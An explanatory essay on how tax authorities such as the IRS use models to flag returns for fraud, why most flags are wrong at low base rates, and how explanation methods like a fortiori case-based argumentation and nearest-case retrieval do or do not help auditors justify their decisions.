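# Human Review of Automated Tax-Fraud Flags: Explanations by Precedent and the Accountability of Auditors

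## From tax return to fraud flag to an official's decision

Most tax systems depend on self-reporting, in which people and businesses calculate what they owe, or what the state owes them, and report it on a return. Tax authorities receive far more returns than their staff could check, and for more than half a century they have used computers to help choose which ones to examine. A statistical model or a set of rules flags some returns as possibly fraudulent, and an official then reviews them. A flag is a reason to examine a return, but it does not establish that anyone cheated.

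The official who examines a flagged return and decides on it is the auditor. (Accountants who check the books of companies also go by that name. They are financial-statement auditors, and their work is different.)

The same automated systems look for both fraud and error, which are easy to confuse. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, while an underpayment can come from a misread form. In the United States, the civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the underpaid tax, compared with 20% for negligence, and the tax agency has to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Models work mostly with amounts, from which intent is hard to infer, so a person has to judge whether the taxpayer meant to deceive.

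### The stages and the people in them

The process starts with data matching, in which computers compare what a taxpayer reported with what employers, banks, customers and suppliers reported about them. Value added tax (VAT), which businesses charge on their sales and reclaim on their purchases, suits this well because every sale between two businesses should appear in the records of both. India's version, the goods and services tax (GST), had more than 16.5 million registered taxpayers in May 2026. *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* (Mondal, 2026), which draws on interviews with officials and accountants, describes how audits there can reconcile several GST returns with electronic invoices and with e-way bills, the electronic documents that accompany goods in transit. A business that claims credit for tax paid to a supplier whose registration the state later cancelled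 will stand out in such a comparison before any official has looked at the case.

The most detailed public account of the steps after matching covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. It appears in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

After matching, a model gives each return a risk score. The score can be based on past audits. The IRS has used this method since 1969 with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function, which is based on detailed audits of a representative sample of taxpayers. Several newer IRS models don't need past audits. They estimate what each line of a return should contain, given how the lines usually relate to one another, and compare the estimate with what the taxpayer wrote. The wider the gap, the higher the risk score for that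 line. Because these models are not trained on which returns turned out to be wrong, they measure only how unusual a return is, and many honest people file unusual returns in some years.

Managers then either set a score threshold above which the system flags a return, or have staff work down a ranked list, starting with the highest scores, until time runs out. The IRS uses its formula to rank returns this way. Although this human decision does not concern any particular case, it roughly determines how many honest taxpayers the authority will contact.

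Returns in the IRS queue go through classification before any audit. This step determines which items, if any, an auditor should examine and what kind of auditor should do it. Employees used to classify returns by hand, and according to IRS managers, different employees given the same pool of returns reached different results. A model now does this work for individual income tax, and the agency has moved 14 classification employees to audits, which it expects to bring in about $26 million a year in extra assessments. The change removed one of the points at which a person looked at a return before the taxpayer became involved.

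The information the remaining people see depends on their division. For an individual return, the auditor receives the three issues that the model ranked highest, as recommendations that the auditor and manager can drop or add to. For mid-sized corporations (assets of $10 million to $250 million), further filters or human classifiers, or both, select the high-risk returns from the model's output. The classifiers never see the model's scores. Managers told TIGTA that an odd line on a return does not translate directly into an issue to audit. Withholding the scores prevents classifiers from relying on them, but also deprives classifiers of any information they carry.

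The next stage is the examination, the IRS's term for an audit. The auditor writes to the taxpayer, asks for records, and reads them or visits the premises. This is usually the first stage at which anyone has evidence that the model did not have, such as receipts, a contract, or an explanation of why last year was unusual. It is also when most taxpayers learn that their return is in question. The letter lists the items being examined and the records the auditor wants, but it does not give a score. If the return claims a refund, the tax authority may hold the money while it checks, so a flag can harm a taxpayer before anyone has made a decision.

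The auditor then either accepts the return as filed, which the IRS calls a no-change result, or proposes adjustments, listed by issue, amount and year. A taxpayer who disagrees can go to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals and then to the Tax Court. The appeals officer works from the auditor's file and the taxpayer's objections. The court considers whether the tax is due and ordinarily does not ask how the IRS chose the return. If the auditor's file contains little more than the flag and a sentence agreeing with it, reviewers have little to examine.

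Descriptions of these systems often promise that a human makes the decision, but a case can involve two decisions. The first is whether to pursue an audit or investigation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that an IRS official usually makes this decision after reviewing a risk score or recommendation from the system. The second, whether the taxpayer owes more or lied, comes months later and needs different grounds. A quick glance at a score may be enough to open a case but is nowhere near enough to close one. If a case is opened by mistake, the taxpayer goes through an unpleasant and unnecessary audit but can still be cleared. The line between the two tasks may also shift, because the IRS is piloting an AI agent that prepares cases for auditors.

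### How many flags are right

Suppose an authority receives 1,000,000 returns, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent returns and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 8,000 fraudulent returns and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. Of these 57,500 flags, about 14% are correct.

The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of returns that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraudulent returns that the model flags, and *f* the share of honest returns that it flags. Then:

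share of flags that are right = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Because *p* is small, the false-alarm rate *f* does the most to lower the share of flags that are correct. The table applies the formula to 1,000,000 returns under a few other assumptions, all invented for illustration.

| Returns that are fraudulent | Fraudulent returns flagged | Honest returns flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
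|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

The second row shows how a higher threshold might change the results of the model in the first. Half of the flags would be correct, and 90% fewer honest people would be under suspicion, but 3,000 more frauds would go unexamined. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and where to set it is a policy question rather than a statistical one.

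A model's overall accuracy can hide how often its flags are wrong. In the first row, the model classifies 948,500 of the million returns correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But for an auditor who sees only flagged returns, it is wrong six times out of seven.

An auditor who correctly judges nine in ten flagged cases, whether fraudulent or honest, would confirm 7,200 of the 8,000 real frauds and wrongly confirm 4,950 of the 49,500 honest returns. Of the auditor's fraud findings, 59% would be correct, compared with 14% of the flags, but about two in five of the people the authority accuses of fraud would still be innocent. This calculation assumes that the flag does not influence the auditor. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it, would add to the wrong confirmations. The Dutch childcare benefits affair,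 in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, showed how such mistakes can harm people.

Real agencies seldom publish the numbers this calculation needs. Bulgaria's is a partial exception, though its figures are dated. *Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population-scale VAT networks* (Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues, 2021) used the VAT records of all 312,762 registered businesses in the country for 2016 and 2017, and described the agency's procedure at the time. Each month, the agency's rules marked 15,000 returns as high-risk, further selection cut these to 500, and audits then found that 100 of the taxpayers had taken part in VAT fraud.

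One in five of the audited cases was thus a fraud, a rate not far from that of the worked example. The share of all 15,000 flags that were right is unknown, because no one audited the other 14,500. Some of those may well have been fraudulent, so the 100 frauds found do not mean that fewer than 1% of the flags were right. Nearly all data on tax fraud has this gap, because an authority learns the truth, or something near it, only about the returns it examines.

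Alexopoulos and colleagues built an alternative model that combined the features of each business with its trading links to others. Of the 200 taxpayers to whom it gave the highest fraud probabilities, half joined the agency's high-risk list for the first time that December. The agency compiled that list from past fraud and the operational knowledge of its staff, so the test measured how well the model anticipated the agency's suspicions. That is useful for deciding where to look, but it does not show that half of the 200 had committed fraud.

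The nearest measure for the United States is the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. TIGTA found that a high percentage of IRS audits ended this way, particularly those of businesses. In one older stream of corporate cases, nearly 50% of the audits closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 resulted in no change. The measure is rough. A no-change result may mean that the return was correct, or that the auditor could not trace the money through a partnership with several tiers of owners, and a changed return may contain only an arithmetic error. No-change audits also tend to close sooner, so the rates for recent years look higher than they will once the remaining audits close.

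In a pilot, the IRS found that a newer model for selecting individual returns would bring in more tax per hour of audit work but would also produce more no-change audits. Whether the model is an improvement depends on the target, since it does better on the agency's revenue measure but is worse for honest taxpayers. IRS managers had not decided whether to deploy it when TIGTA reported.

The IRS also could not show that the models it had deployed were better than the methods they replaced. It had tested them before deployment, in pilots or against old audit results, but had no adequate process for checking them afterwards. TIGTA suggested, among other things, comparing the issues the model proposed with the issues auditors pursued. This would help assess human review by showing how often auditors depart from the model and who tends to be right when they do. The IRS agreed to use audit results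 to refine its models and to set up performance measures, provided it had the staff.

### More models, fewer auditors

The IRS has been losing staff while adding AI models. According to GAO, its inventory listed 126 AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. That comparison overstates the growth. The 10 come from a public list, while the 126 come from an internal inventory that includes 65 uses either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The inventory also includes 43 uses that began before August 2022 but were not added until 2023 or later. Still, 84 of the 126 began between June 2022 and June 2025.

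Forty-three of the uses concerned tax compliance and fraud detection, of which 18 were in operation and the rest were in earlier phases. GAO also found that the inventory was incomplete, because criminal investigators had not listed AI tools they were using to gather online information for their cases. By September 2026 the number of uses had risen again. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

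Meanwhile, 31,273 IRS employees, about 30% of the workforce, left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). New hiring reduced the net loss to 28%. Losses were somewhat heavier among revenue agents, who conduct audits (about 33%), and tax examiners, who review and process returns (about 32%). Almost 40% of those who left had more than 11 years' experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026).

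The IRS opened fewer audits as its staff shrank. The number fell from 335,000 in fiscal year 2024 to 205,000 in fiscal year 2025, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service figures reported by the personal-finance site Money. The IRS also collected $3.5 billion less from audits that year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

The decline in numbers has since stopped. In October, Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reported that the agency had made more than 4,000 hires in 2026 and that its headcount had stayed about level. A month later, Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, noted that the headcount was in line with historical levels, but that the inspector general was concerned about how quickly the cuts had come and how many experienced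 employees they had taken. New recruits can restore a headcount within a year, but they do not have a veteran's memory of past cases to compare with a flag that looks wrong.

Technology is meant to fill the gap. A budget proposal of spring 2026 would have cut nearly 4,000 more posts, and Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026) quoted the proposal's warning that without modernisation the agency could not keep up its performance with fewer people. IRS officials described two difficulties to GAO. The first is that a model that ranks returns for audit is useless without auditors, and the agency might abandon one such model for that reason. The second is that models learn from audit results, and fewer audits mean fewer results to learn from, just when new tax laws are changing how people fill in their returns. The same shortage would affect any system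 that cites past cases to the auditor, because those cases come from finished audits.

The IRS also has fewer people overseeing its models. The research unit at the centre of the agency's AI work lost 63 employees who had supported that work, and the AI governance team lost more than three quarters of its staff. In March 2025 the IRS suspended its central reviews of new AI uses. A February 2026 policy restored expert review for uses designated as high-impact.

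### What the auditor may see beside the flag

With less time per case and less experience, an auditor depends more on whatever information arrives with the flag. A score alone is hard to dispute or use. Developers have therefore created several kinds of model explanation, which is information that accompanies a model's output and is meant to show why the model produced it. One invented case can illustrate them all. A self-employed electrician reports vehicle costs of $22,000 and a loss for the second year running. The model gives the return a risk score of 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60.

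A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. SHAP, the best-known method, assigns each input a part of the difference between this score and the average score, and the parts add up exactly to that difference. If the average score is 0.20, the parts might be +0.38 for the vehicle costs, +0.21 for the repeated loss and −0.08 for a long record of filing on time.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the return that would have removed the flag. If the electrician had reported vehicle costs of $13,000, the score would have been 0.58 and no auditor would have reviewed the return. This helps the auditor judge how close the case was to the threshold for a flag, but a dishonest taxpayer could also use it to learn what to report next year.

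An explanation by similar past cases shows the auditor earlier returns alongside the new one. The auditor might see returns from three tradespeople with high vehicle costs and repeated losses, each with its recorded audit outcome. A past case serves as a precedent when it supports the same outcome in the new case. The term comes from the courts, but a precedent here is usually a labelled database row that no judge has ruled on.

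The list of three issues that IRS auditors receive with an individual return is similar to feature attribution, but simpler. It names the lines that differed most from the model's predictions, without giving the numbers.

### Explaining a flag and justifying a decision

Each of these explanations concerns why the model flagged the electrician's return, not whether the electrician owes more tax. A model explanation is good if it is faithful to the model, which here means that the vehicle costs really did drive the score. A justification gives reasons that show a decision is right under the law and the facts, and it would be just as strong if the model had never existed.

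The explanation of a flag does not show whether the decision against the taxpayer is right. Suppose the electrician covers a large rural district, drives 40,000 miles a year and has a logbook to prove it. Disallowing the costs would be wrong, even though the attribution was perfectly faithful. Or suppose the model raised the flag for a poor reason, perhaps something in the postcode, and the auditor then found forged fuel receipts. The explanation of the flag would embarrass the authority, but the decision against the taxpayer would be sound.

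In practice they blur because the same words can serve as both. "Vehicle costs far above the norm for the trade" looks like a reason when an auditor writes it in the file, but tax law does not forbid costs above the norm. It requires that the taxpayer incurred them for the business and can show it, and the auditor's note addresses neither point. A finding of fraud would also require evidence of intent, which a ranking of inputs does not provide.

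Model explanations can still help an auditor. A faithful explanation directs attention to the vehicle costs, so the auditor asks for the logbook, which can support a decision either way. The problem arises when the auditor skips the logbook. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An appeals officer who asks why the electrician must pay wants a justification, and even an accurate chart of what moved the score does not provide one.

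Similar past cases are hard to classify because they could plausibly both explain a flag and justify the official's decision. They may help explain the flag to the extent that the model learned from cases like them. They also resemble a long-accepted form of legal justification, that the authority should treat a taxpayer as it treated others in similar cases. An auditor could make that argument in good faith to a taxpayer or an appeals officer. Whether it holds depends on what makes the cases alike and whether the earlier decisions were right. A database row with the amounts and the word "fraud" does not include the auditor's reasons for entering that word.

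## How an explanation by precedent is built

A fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA) is a method for building an argument out of such rows. It needs a model's prediction, such as "fraud", and a case base, a store of past cases with recorded outcomes. A program searches the case base for a precedent with the predicted outcome, lists how the new case (the focus case) differs from it, and works through possible objections to relying on the precedent.

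### From court rulings to training data

The method comes from research on artificial intelligence and law, which has tried since the 1980s to reproduce how lawyers argue from earlier rulings. HYPO, an early program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, dealt with US trade secrets law. It could cite a past case for one side, then respond for the other side by pointing out how that case differed from the new one or by citing a ruling that went the opposite way. Vincent Aleven's later program, CATO, added replies that downplay such differences.

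These programs generated arguments but did not establish when a precedent obliges a court to decide a certain way. The philosopher John Horty answered that question with a theory of precedential constraint, published in 2011 and extended in 2019. It rests on a fortiori reasoning, by which a case at least as strong as a decided one in every relevant respect must get the same outcome. Suppose a company won a trade secrets case. It had guarded its secret and the defendant had deceived it, but it had also told some outsiders, and the information was available elsewhere. A later plaintiff with the same two points in its favour and no new points against it must also win. If nobody deceived the later plaintiff, the earlier ruling does not bind the court.

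Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, applied legal reasoning from precedent to machine learning. Because a model learns from labelled past cases, they treated each training record as a decided case and its label as the ruling. The model's prediction for a new record was then the ruling to be supported. This reverses the legal approach, since a court works from the facts towards an outcome, while the program starts with the model's outcome and gathers precedents in its favour. They also acknowledged that nobody knows how the people who labelled the training records reasoned, so the program can only reconstruct an argument that lawyers would recognise.

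### When a precedent forces an outcome

A fictional VAT refund claim, *f*, illustrates the definitions. A business may claim a refund when it has paid more VAT on its purchases than it charged on its sales. A model has predicted that *f* is fraudulent, and auditors have already decided three other claims, A, B and C. An invoice counts as matched if the supplier's records show the same sale.

| Claim | Refund as a share of turnover | Months since registration | Invoices matched | Late filings | Outcome |
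|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus case *f* | 0.40 | 5 | 60% | 2 | fraud (predicted) |
| A | 0.35 | 8 | 55% | 1 | fraud |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 70% | 1 | fraud |
| C | 0.45 | 4 | 58% | 0 | legitimate |

The symbols below follow, with small changes, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. Each column of facts is a dimension, which is a feature together with an order on its values:

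*d* = (*V*, ≤ₛ, ≤ₜ)

Here *V* is the set of possible values, and *s* and *t* are the two possible outcomes. The expression *v* ≤ₛ *w* means that *w* is at least as strong a sign of outcome *s* as *v* is. The order for *t* is the reverse of the order for *s*, so whatever strengthens the case for fraud weakens the case for legitimacy to the same extent.

A dimension has a positive tendency for an outcome if higher values favour that outcome, and a negative tendency if they count against it. For fraud, refund share and the number of late filings have a positive tendency, while months since registration and matched invoices have a negative one. With *s* as fraud, 8 ≤ₛ 5 therefore holds for months since registration, because a newer business is more suspect.

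Experts can set the tendencies, or a program can estimate them. Prakken and Ratsma used the correlation of each feature with the outcome, and Peters and colleagues used the coefficients of a logistic regression. Either way, each dimension has a single tendency, whatever the values of the other dimensions. This is a limitation for VAT because a single tendency for the refund share cannot fit both exporters and restaurants. Exports usually carry no VAT, so an honest exporter may reclaim a large share of its turnover every month, while the same share would look odd for a restaurant.

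The relevant differences between a precedent *c* and the focus case *f* are the dimensions on which *f* falls short:

*D*(*c*, *f*) = { *d* : *v*(*d*, *c*) ≰ₛ *v*(*d*, *f*) }, where *s* is the outcome of *c*

Here *v*(*d*, *c*) is the value of dimension *d* in case *c*. A dimension is in the set if its value in the focus case does not support the precedent's outcome at least as strongly as its value in the precedent does. Differences that make the focus case stronger for that outcome do not count.

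Compared with A, claim *f* has a higher refund share, a newer business behind it and more late filings. It is a weaker case of fraud only because 60% of its invoices match, compared with 55% of A's. So *D*(A, *f*) = {invoices matched}.

An outcome *s* is forced if the case base contains a precedent *c* with outcome *s* for which *D*(*c*, *f*) is empty. If A is the only fraud precedent, no precedent forces "fraud". C does not force "legitimate" either, because *f* has two late filings and C had none.

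Claim *f* is at least as strong a case of fraud as B on all four dimensions, so *D*(B, *f*) = ∅ and adding B forces "fraud". B was a weaker case and still turned out to be fraud, so by a fortiori reasoning *f* must be fraud too. B binds and A does not, even though B is further from *f* than A is on three of the four dimensions and no closer on the fourth.

"Forced" is a strong word for the result of comparing four numbers with four others. A business that opened five months ago may claim a large refund because it has just bought its equipment, but the table has no column for equipment purchases. The owner of *f* could justify the refund with the purchase invoices, and the program would still report a forced outcome.

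When no precedent forces the outcome, the program has to choose one to argue from. A best precedent for *f* is a case *c* in the case base that meets two conditions:

- *c* has the same outcome as *f*;
- no other case *c*′ with that outcome has *D*(*c*′, *f*) ⊂ *D*(*c*, *f*).

The symbol ⊂ means "is a smaller set contained in". A is a best precedent until B is added to the case base. A then stops being one because B's set is empty, and the empty set ⊂ {invoices matched}, which is A's set.

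The rule can count many precedents as best. A fraud precedent stronger than *f* on the refund share, the age of the business and late filings would have three relevant differences to A's one, but it would still count as best alongside A because neither set of differences contains the other. On full data sets about mushrooms, telecom customers and university applicants, Prakken and Ratsma found averages of about 82, 77 and 106 best precedents per case, respectively. With that many, the choice of which one to show is close to arbitrary.

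In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022) instead proposed picking the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones with the most values identical to the focus case. This cut the averages to between two and six. They still called their definition somewhat ad hoc, and it treats every dimension as equally important.

### The dispute over precedent A

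With B removed again, AF-CBA tests A in a formal dispute, because A supports the prediction only in part. The dispute is between a proponent, which defends the outcome "fraud", and an opponent, which attacks it. Both are routines in one program, and no person takes part.

The rules come from abstract argumentation, a theory Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It models only which arguments attack which, not what they are about. An argument stands if there is an answer to every attack on it, to every attack on those answers, and so on. In the game, the players take turns attacking the previous move, and a player with no move left loses. An explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, meaning a set of replies that covers every move the opponent could make.

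The proponent starts by citing A. The opponent can then distinguish A, which means pointing to the relevant difference:

*Worse*(A, {(invoices matched, 60%)})

More of the invoices match than in A, so this is a weaker case of fraud. The proponent replies that the other dimensions make up for it:

*Compensates*(A, {(refund share, 0.40), (months, 5), (late filings, 2)}, {(invoices matched, 60%)})

The rules contain no reply to a compensation move, so this line of the dispute ends there.

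The opponent can also answer the citation of A with a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome. C is a troubling one because its refund share was higher than *f*'s, its business was newer and fewer of its invoices matched, yet an auditor found it legitimate. Only the late filings make *f* look worse than C. The rules would exclude C if A's relevant differences from *f* were a proper subset of C's, but they are not, since *D*(A, *f*) = {invoices matched} and *D*(C, *f*) = {late filings}.

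Citing another fraud precedent against C would not usually help the proponent. The proponent's reply must be one that the opponent's argument does not attack in return, and two precedents with opposite outcomes that both differ from the focus case normally attack each other. The proponent uses a transformation instead:

*Transformed*(A, A′)

A′ is a copy of A in which the program has replaced the troublesome value with the focus case's value. A′ has a refund share of 0.35, 8 months since registration, 60% of invoices matched, 1 late filing and the outcome "fraud". Claim *f* has no relevant differences from A′, so A′ would force "fraud" if it were a real case. C cannot attack A′ and the opponent has no moves left, so the proponent wins.

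But no auditor decided A′. It rests on the assumption that A would still have been fraud if 60% of its invoices had matched. That is easy to accept when the gap is five percentage points, but the basic version of the method would allow the same move if 95% of the invoices in *f* had matched. The transformation also doesn't explain C. An auditor would want to know why a colleague cleared a claim that looked worse on three counts, and the reason might apply to *f* as well.

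Prakken and Ratsma suggested how such a result could look to a user without the formal notation. For the VAT claim, a text along those lines would be:

> The model predicts that this claim is fraudulent. That prediction follows from claim A if the differences that make this claim look more like fraud outweigh the one that makes it look less like fraud. This claim looks less like fraud than A because more of its invoices matched (60% against 55%). It looks more like fraud because the refund is a larger share of turnover (0.40 against 0.35), the business registered more recently (5 months ago against 8), and it has more late filings (2 against 1).

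The "if" in the first paragraph is the most useful word in the text because it gives the auditor an assumption to accept or reject, and a reason to ask about the 40% of invoices that do not match. Prakken and Ratsma's sample wording for a case of this type contains only the two lists of differences and no counterexample, so an auditor who read the VAT version would not learn that claim C exists. A fuller text would add that an auditor cleared claim C, which came from a newer business and had a higher refund share, fewer matched invoices and no late filings.

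If B were in the case base, the text would be reduced to the statement that B forces the outcome "fraud" because the claim has no relevant differences from B. This shorter text is easier to read and leaves the auditor with less to question.

These disputes are never more than three moves deep, because no move can answer a compensation or a transformation. But they can be very wide, since each counterexample opens another branch. Peters and colleagues measured the disputes produced when they used AF-CBA itself to make predictions. On records of criminal reoffending, the average dispute had more than 70 branches and the largest had over 1,000. Long lists of features are also hard to read. Prakken and Ratsma thought their comparison of two mushrooms on more than 20 features already needed trimming, and a tax return has many more entries.

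### What the method takes from the model

AF-CBA built the dispute from the table of claims, the tendencies and the predicted outcome, and it never uses the model's internal workings. If the model had flagged *f* because of the owner's postcode, the proponent would still have cited A and compensated for the matched invoices in the same way.

A tax authority could use the method with a model whose workings the vendor keeps secret, or with one too complex for anyone to follow. It could also replace the model and keep the same form of explanation.

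The drawback is that the text does not explain why the model raised the flag. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledged that their method shows how a different, more readable model could justify the prediction, and that this may deviate completely from how the original model works. An auditor therefore cannot use it to discover that a flag had an improper cause. Van Woerkom and colleagues warned that such a justification is at high risk of becoming a rationalisation unless its inputs reflect the real reasons for the black-box model's prediction.

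Citing A also falls short of a justification under tax law, since it supports only giving *f* the label that A received.

There is no gap between the flag and its explanation if the system bases its prediction on the precedents themselves. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) describes such a system, which Daphne Odekerken and Floris Bex designed for fraudulent web shops. It labels a shop as fraudulent, honest or neither, depending on which outcome, if any, the precedents force, and shows the user the precedent responsible. A user who disagrees can add facts to the case and correct the label, and the corrected case is added to the case base. This is closer to how precedent works in law, where a court can distinguish an old case by naming a fact that nobody had considered before.

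### Giving some precedents and differences more weight

Prakken and Ratsma called their method a top-level model because it doesn't include reasons why a difference does or doesn't matter. Researchers have since tried to add some.

Case bases contain contradictory precedents, so a case can count as binding even though most similar cases went the other way. *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases Using Authoritativeness* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2022) proposed scoring each precedent by how far the rest of the case base supports it. This replaces the assumption that similar cases always get the same outcome with the weaker assumption that they usually do.

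To score a precedent, the program finds every case that is at least as strong for the precedent's outcome on all dimensions. It counts those with the same outcome (*a*, which includes the precedent itself) and those with the opposite outcome (*b*). Suppose the VAT case base holds *N* = 2,000 claims. Twelve are at least as strong for fraud as A, of which 11 were fraud. Thirty are at least as strong as B, of which 24 were fraud. The researchers compared four measures of authoritativeness:

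| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Absolute | *a* / *N* | 0.0055 | 0.012 |
| Product | relative × absolute | 0.0050 | 0.0096 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × relative × absolute / (relative + absolute) | 0.011 | 0.024 |

Under the revised rule, a precedent with fewer relevant differences displaces another only if it is at least as authoritative. B is less authoritative than A by the relative measure, so it no longer displaces A and the program may cite either. If the program cites A, the auditor gets the conditional text instead of the statement that B forces the outcome. B still displaces A by the other three measures. The choice of measure can therefore determine how certain the explanation sounds.

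After tests on six data sets, Peters and colleagues generally preferred the harmonic mean. Its general form also lets the user give one ingredient more weight than the other. On records of 7,032 telecom customers, it reduced the number of conflicting forced outcomes from 19,484 to 4. The relative measure was about as good at this but left far more precedents to choose from. On US Supreme Court cases, it raised the average number of best precedents from 29 to 345, while the harmonic mean raised it to 44.

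All four measures give higher scores when decisions agree, whether or not the outcomes were right. If auditors had wrongly treated one kind of business as fraudulent for years, those decisions would support one another and score highly.

The same paper offers a variant for organisations that no longer have the training data or may not show it to staff. It fills the case base with the model's own earlier predictions. The researchers trained a model on half of the telecom records, added its predictions for the other half to the case base one at a time, and found no serious effect on measures such as the number of best precedents. For a tax authority, this variant would drastically change what a precedent means. "Claim A was fraud" would mean that the model had predicted fraud for claim A, so earlier flags would be used to justify new ones. Peters and colleagues say that users must always know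 when a system works this way.

Prakken and Ratsma let any differences compensate for any others, and even let the proponent offer nothing in compensation. This guarantees that AF-CBA can justify any prediction for which there is a precedent to cite. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) uses domain knowledge to decide which differences compensate for which, and uses a rule-learning program to help experts define that knowledge.

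Their 2026 paper includes a simpler version based on SHAP, the feature-attribution method. Let *φ*(*d*) be the overall SHAP importance of dimension *d*, and let Φ(*X*) be the sum of the absolute importances of the dimensions in a set *X*. A set *X* of stronger dimensions may compensate for a separate set *Y* of weaker ones if

(Φ(*X*) − Φ(*Y*)) / Φ(*Y*) > *δ*

The researchers set *δ* at 2.0, so *X* must be more than three times as important as *Y*. Suppose the importances in the VAT model are 0.30 for the refund share, 0.12 for months since registration, 0.05 for late filings and 0.14 for matched invoices. The first three are the stronger dimensions and add up to 0.47. Since (0.47 − 0.14) / 0.14 is about 2.4, the compensation succeeds. If matched invoices had an importance of 0.20, the result would be about 1.4, and the proponent could not use these three dimensions to defend A.

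This is a real constraint, but it compares dimensions and ignores the size of the gap. A match rate of 95% against 55% would need no more compensation than one of 60% against 55%. Van Woerkom and colleagues had already pointed out the general problem with an example from predicting reoffending, where a five-year age difference may be negligible but a 30-year difference is not. They proposed letting the decision depend on the values in both cases.

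SHAP values also bring some of the model's behaviour into the dispute. If the model gives too little weight to matched invoices, they will also count for too little in the dispute. But the program receives only one importance figure per dimension and does not trace how the model reached this particular flag. Peters and colleagues concede that a black-box component remains when a program discovers the preferences automatically.

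The more elaborate 2025 version first uses the rule-learning program to find groups of cases, such as businesses under a year old, and then calculates the importances within each group. A large refund could then have a different weight for exporters than for restaurants, but its tendency would be the same for both.

Preferences can also come from legal reasoning. In the trade secrets example, Prakken and Ratsma suggested defending a compensation on the ground that the law values honesty above competition. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2024), in *Arguments based on domain rules in prediction justifications*, added arguments about whether a familiar rule of the field applies to the case. For the VAT claim, such a rule might be that a business cannot reclaim tax on an invoice from an unregistered supplier. One side could argue that the rule covers the unmatched invoices, and the other that the suppliers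 were registered when they made the sales. This extension comes closest to an argument that an appeals officer could assess, because it concerns a legal condition for the refund, but it needs facts that are not in the table.

### Retrieving the nearest cases instead

A simpler way to use past cases is to show the auditor those that most resemble the new one. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes such a system, built for a major Dutch bank where analysts check transactions that a model has flagged. The analyst chooses a number *k*, and the program retrieves the *k* most similar past transactions known to be either fraud or false alarms. It plots them around the new transaction, placing more similar cases closer and showing fraud and false alarms in different colours. If most of these cases are false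 alarms, the alert is less credible.

The method depends on how it measures distance. Weerts and colleagues used the weighted Euclidean distance between two cases *a* and *b*:

distance(*a*, *b*) = √ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)²

For each feature *j*, the program squares the difference between the two cases and multiplies it by a weight *w*ⱼ. It then adds up the results and takes the square root.

The closeness of two transactions was measured in four ways. One compares the features directly, with equal weights. Another compares SHAP values, so that two transactions are close if the same inputs moved the model's score in the same way. The other two compare features but weight them by SHAP importance, either on average across the data or for the alert in question. SHAP was included because a model may treat near-identical transactions quite differently. For example, if it first checks whether the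 amount exceeds $10,000, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 may go through entirely different steps. Three of the four measures thus depend on the model, while AF-CBA in its basic form does not.

The two methods give different results for the past VAT claims. Dividing each gap by a typical spread makes the columns comparable. These spreads might be 0.10 for the refund share, 6 months, 10 percentage points of matched invoices and 2 late filings. With equal weights, A is then at a distance of 1.00 from the focus case, C at 1.15 and B at 1.64.

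B, the only precedent that forces the outcome, is the furthest away because distance counts differences in either direction, whereas AF-CBA ignores those that make the focus case stronger. C, which AF-CBA's plain text might leave out, is the second-nearest neighbour. An analyst who asked for two cases would see one fraud and one legitimate claim, and would have good reason to hesitate.

An auditor can use the neighbours to estimate how often similar cases were fraud. Weighting the three claims by inverse distance gives a fraud share of 65%. This helps the auditor judge whether the flag is right, but it is hard to explain to a taxpayer as a reason. AF-CBA instead gives one precedent and a stated assumption, which a taxpayer or an appeals officer can dispute.

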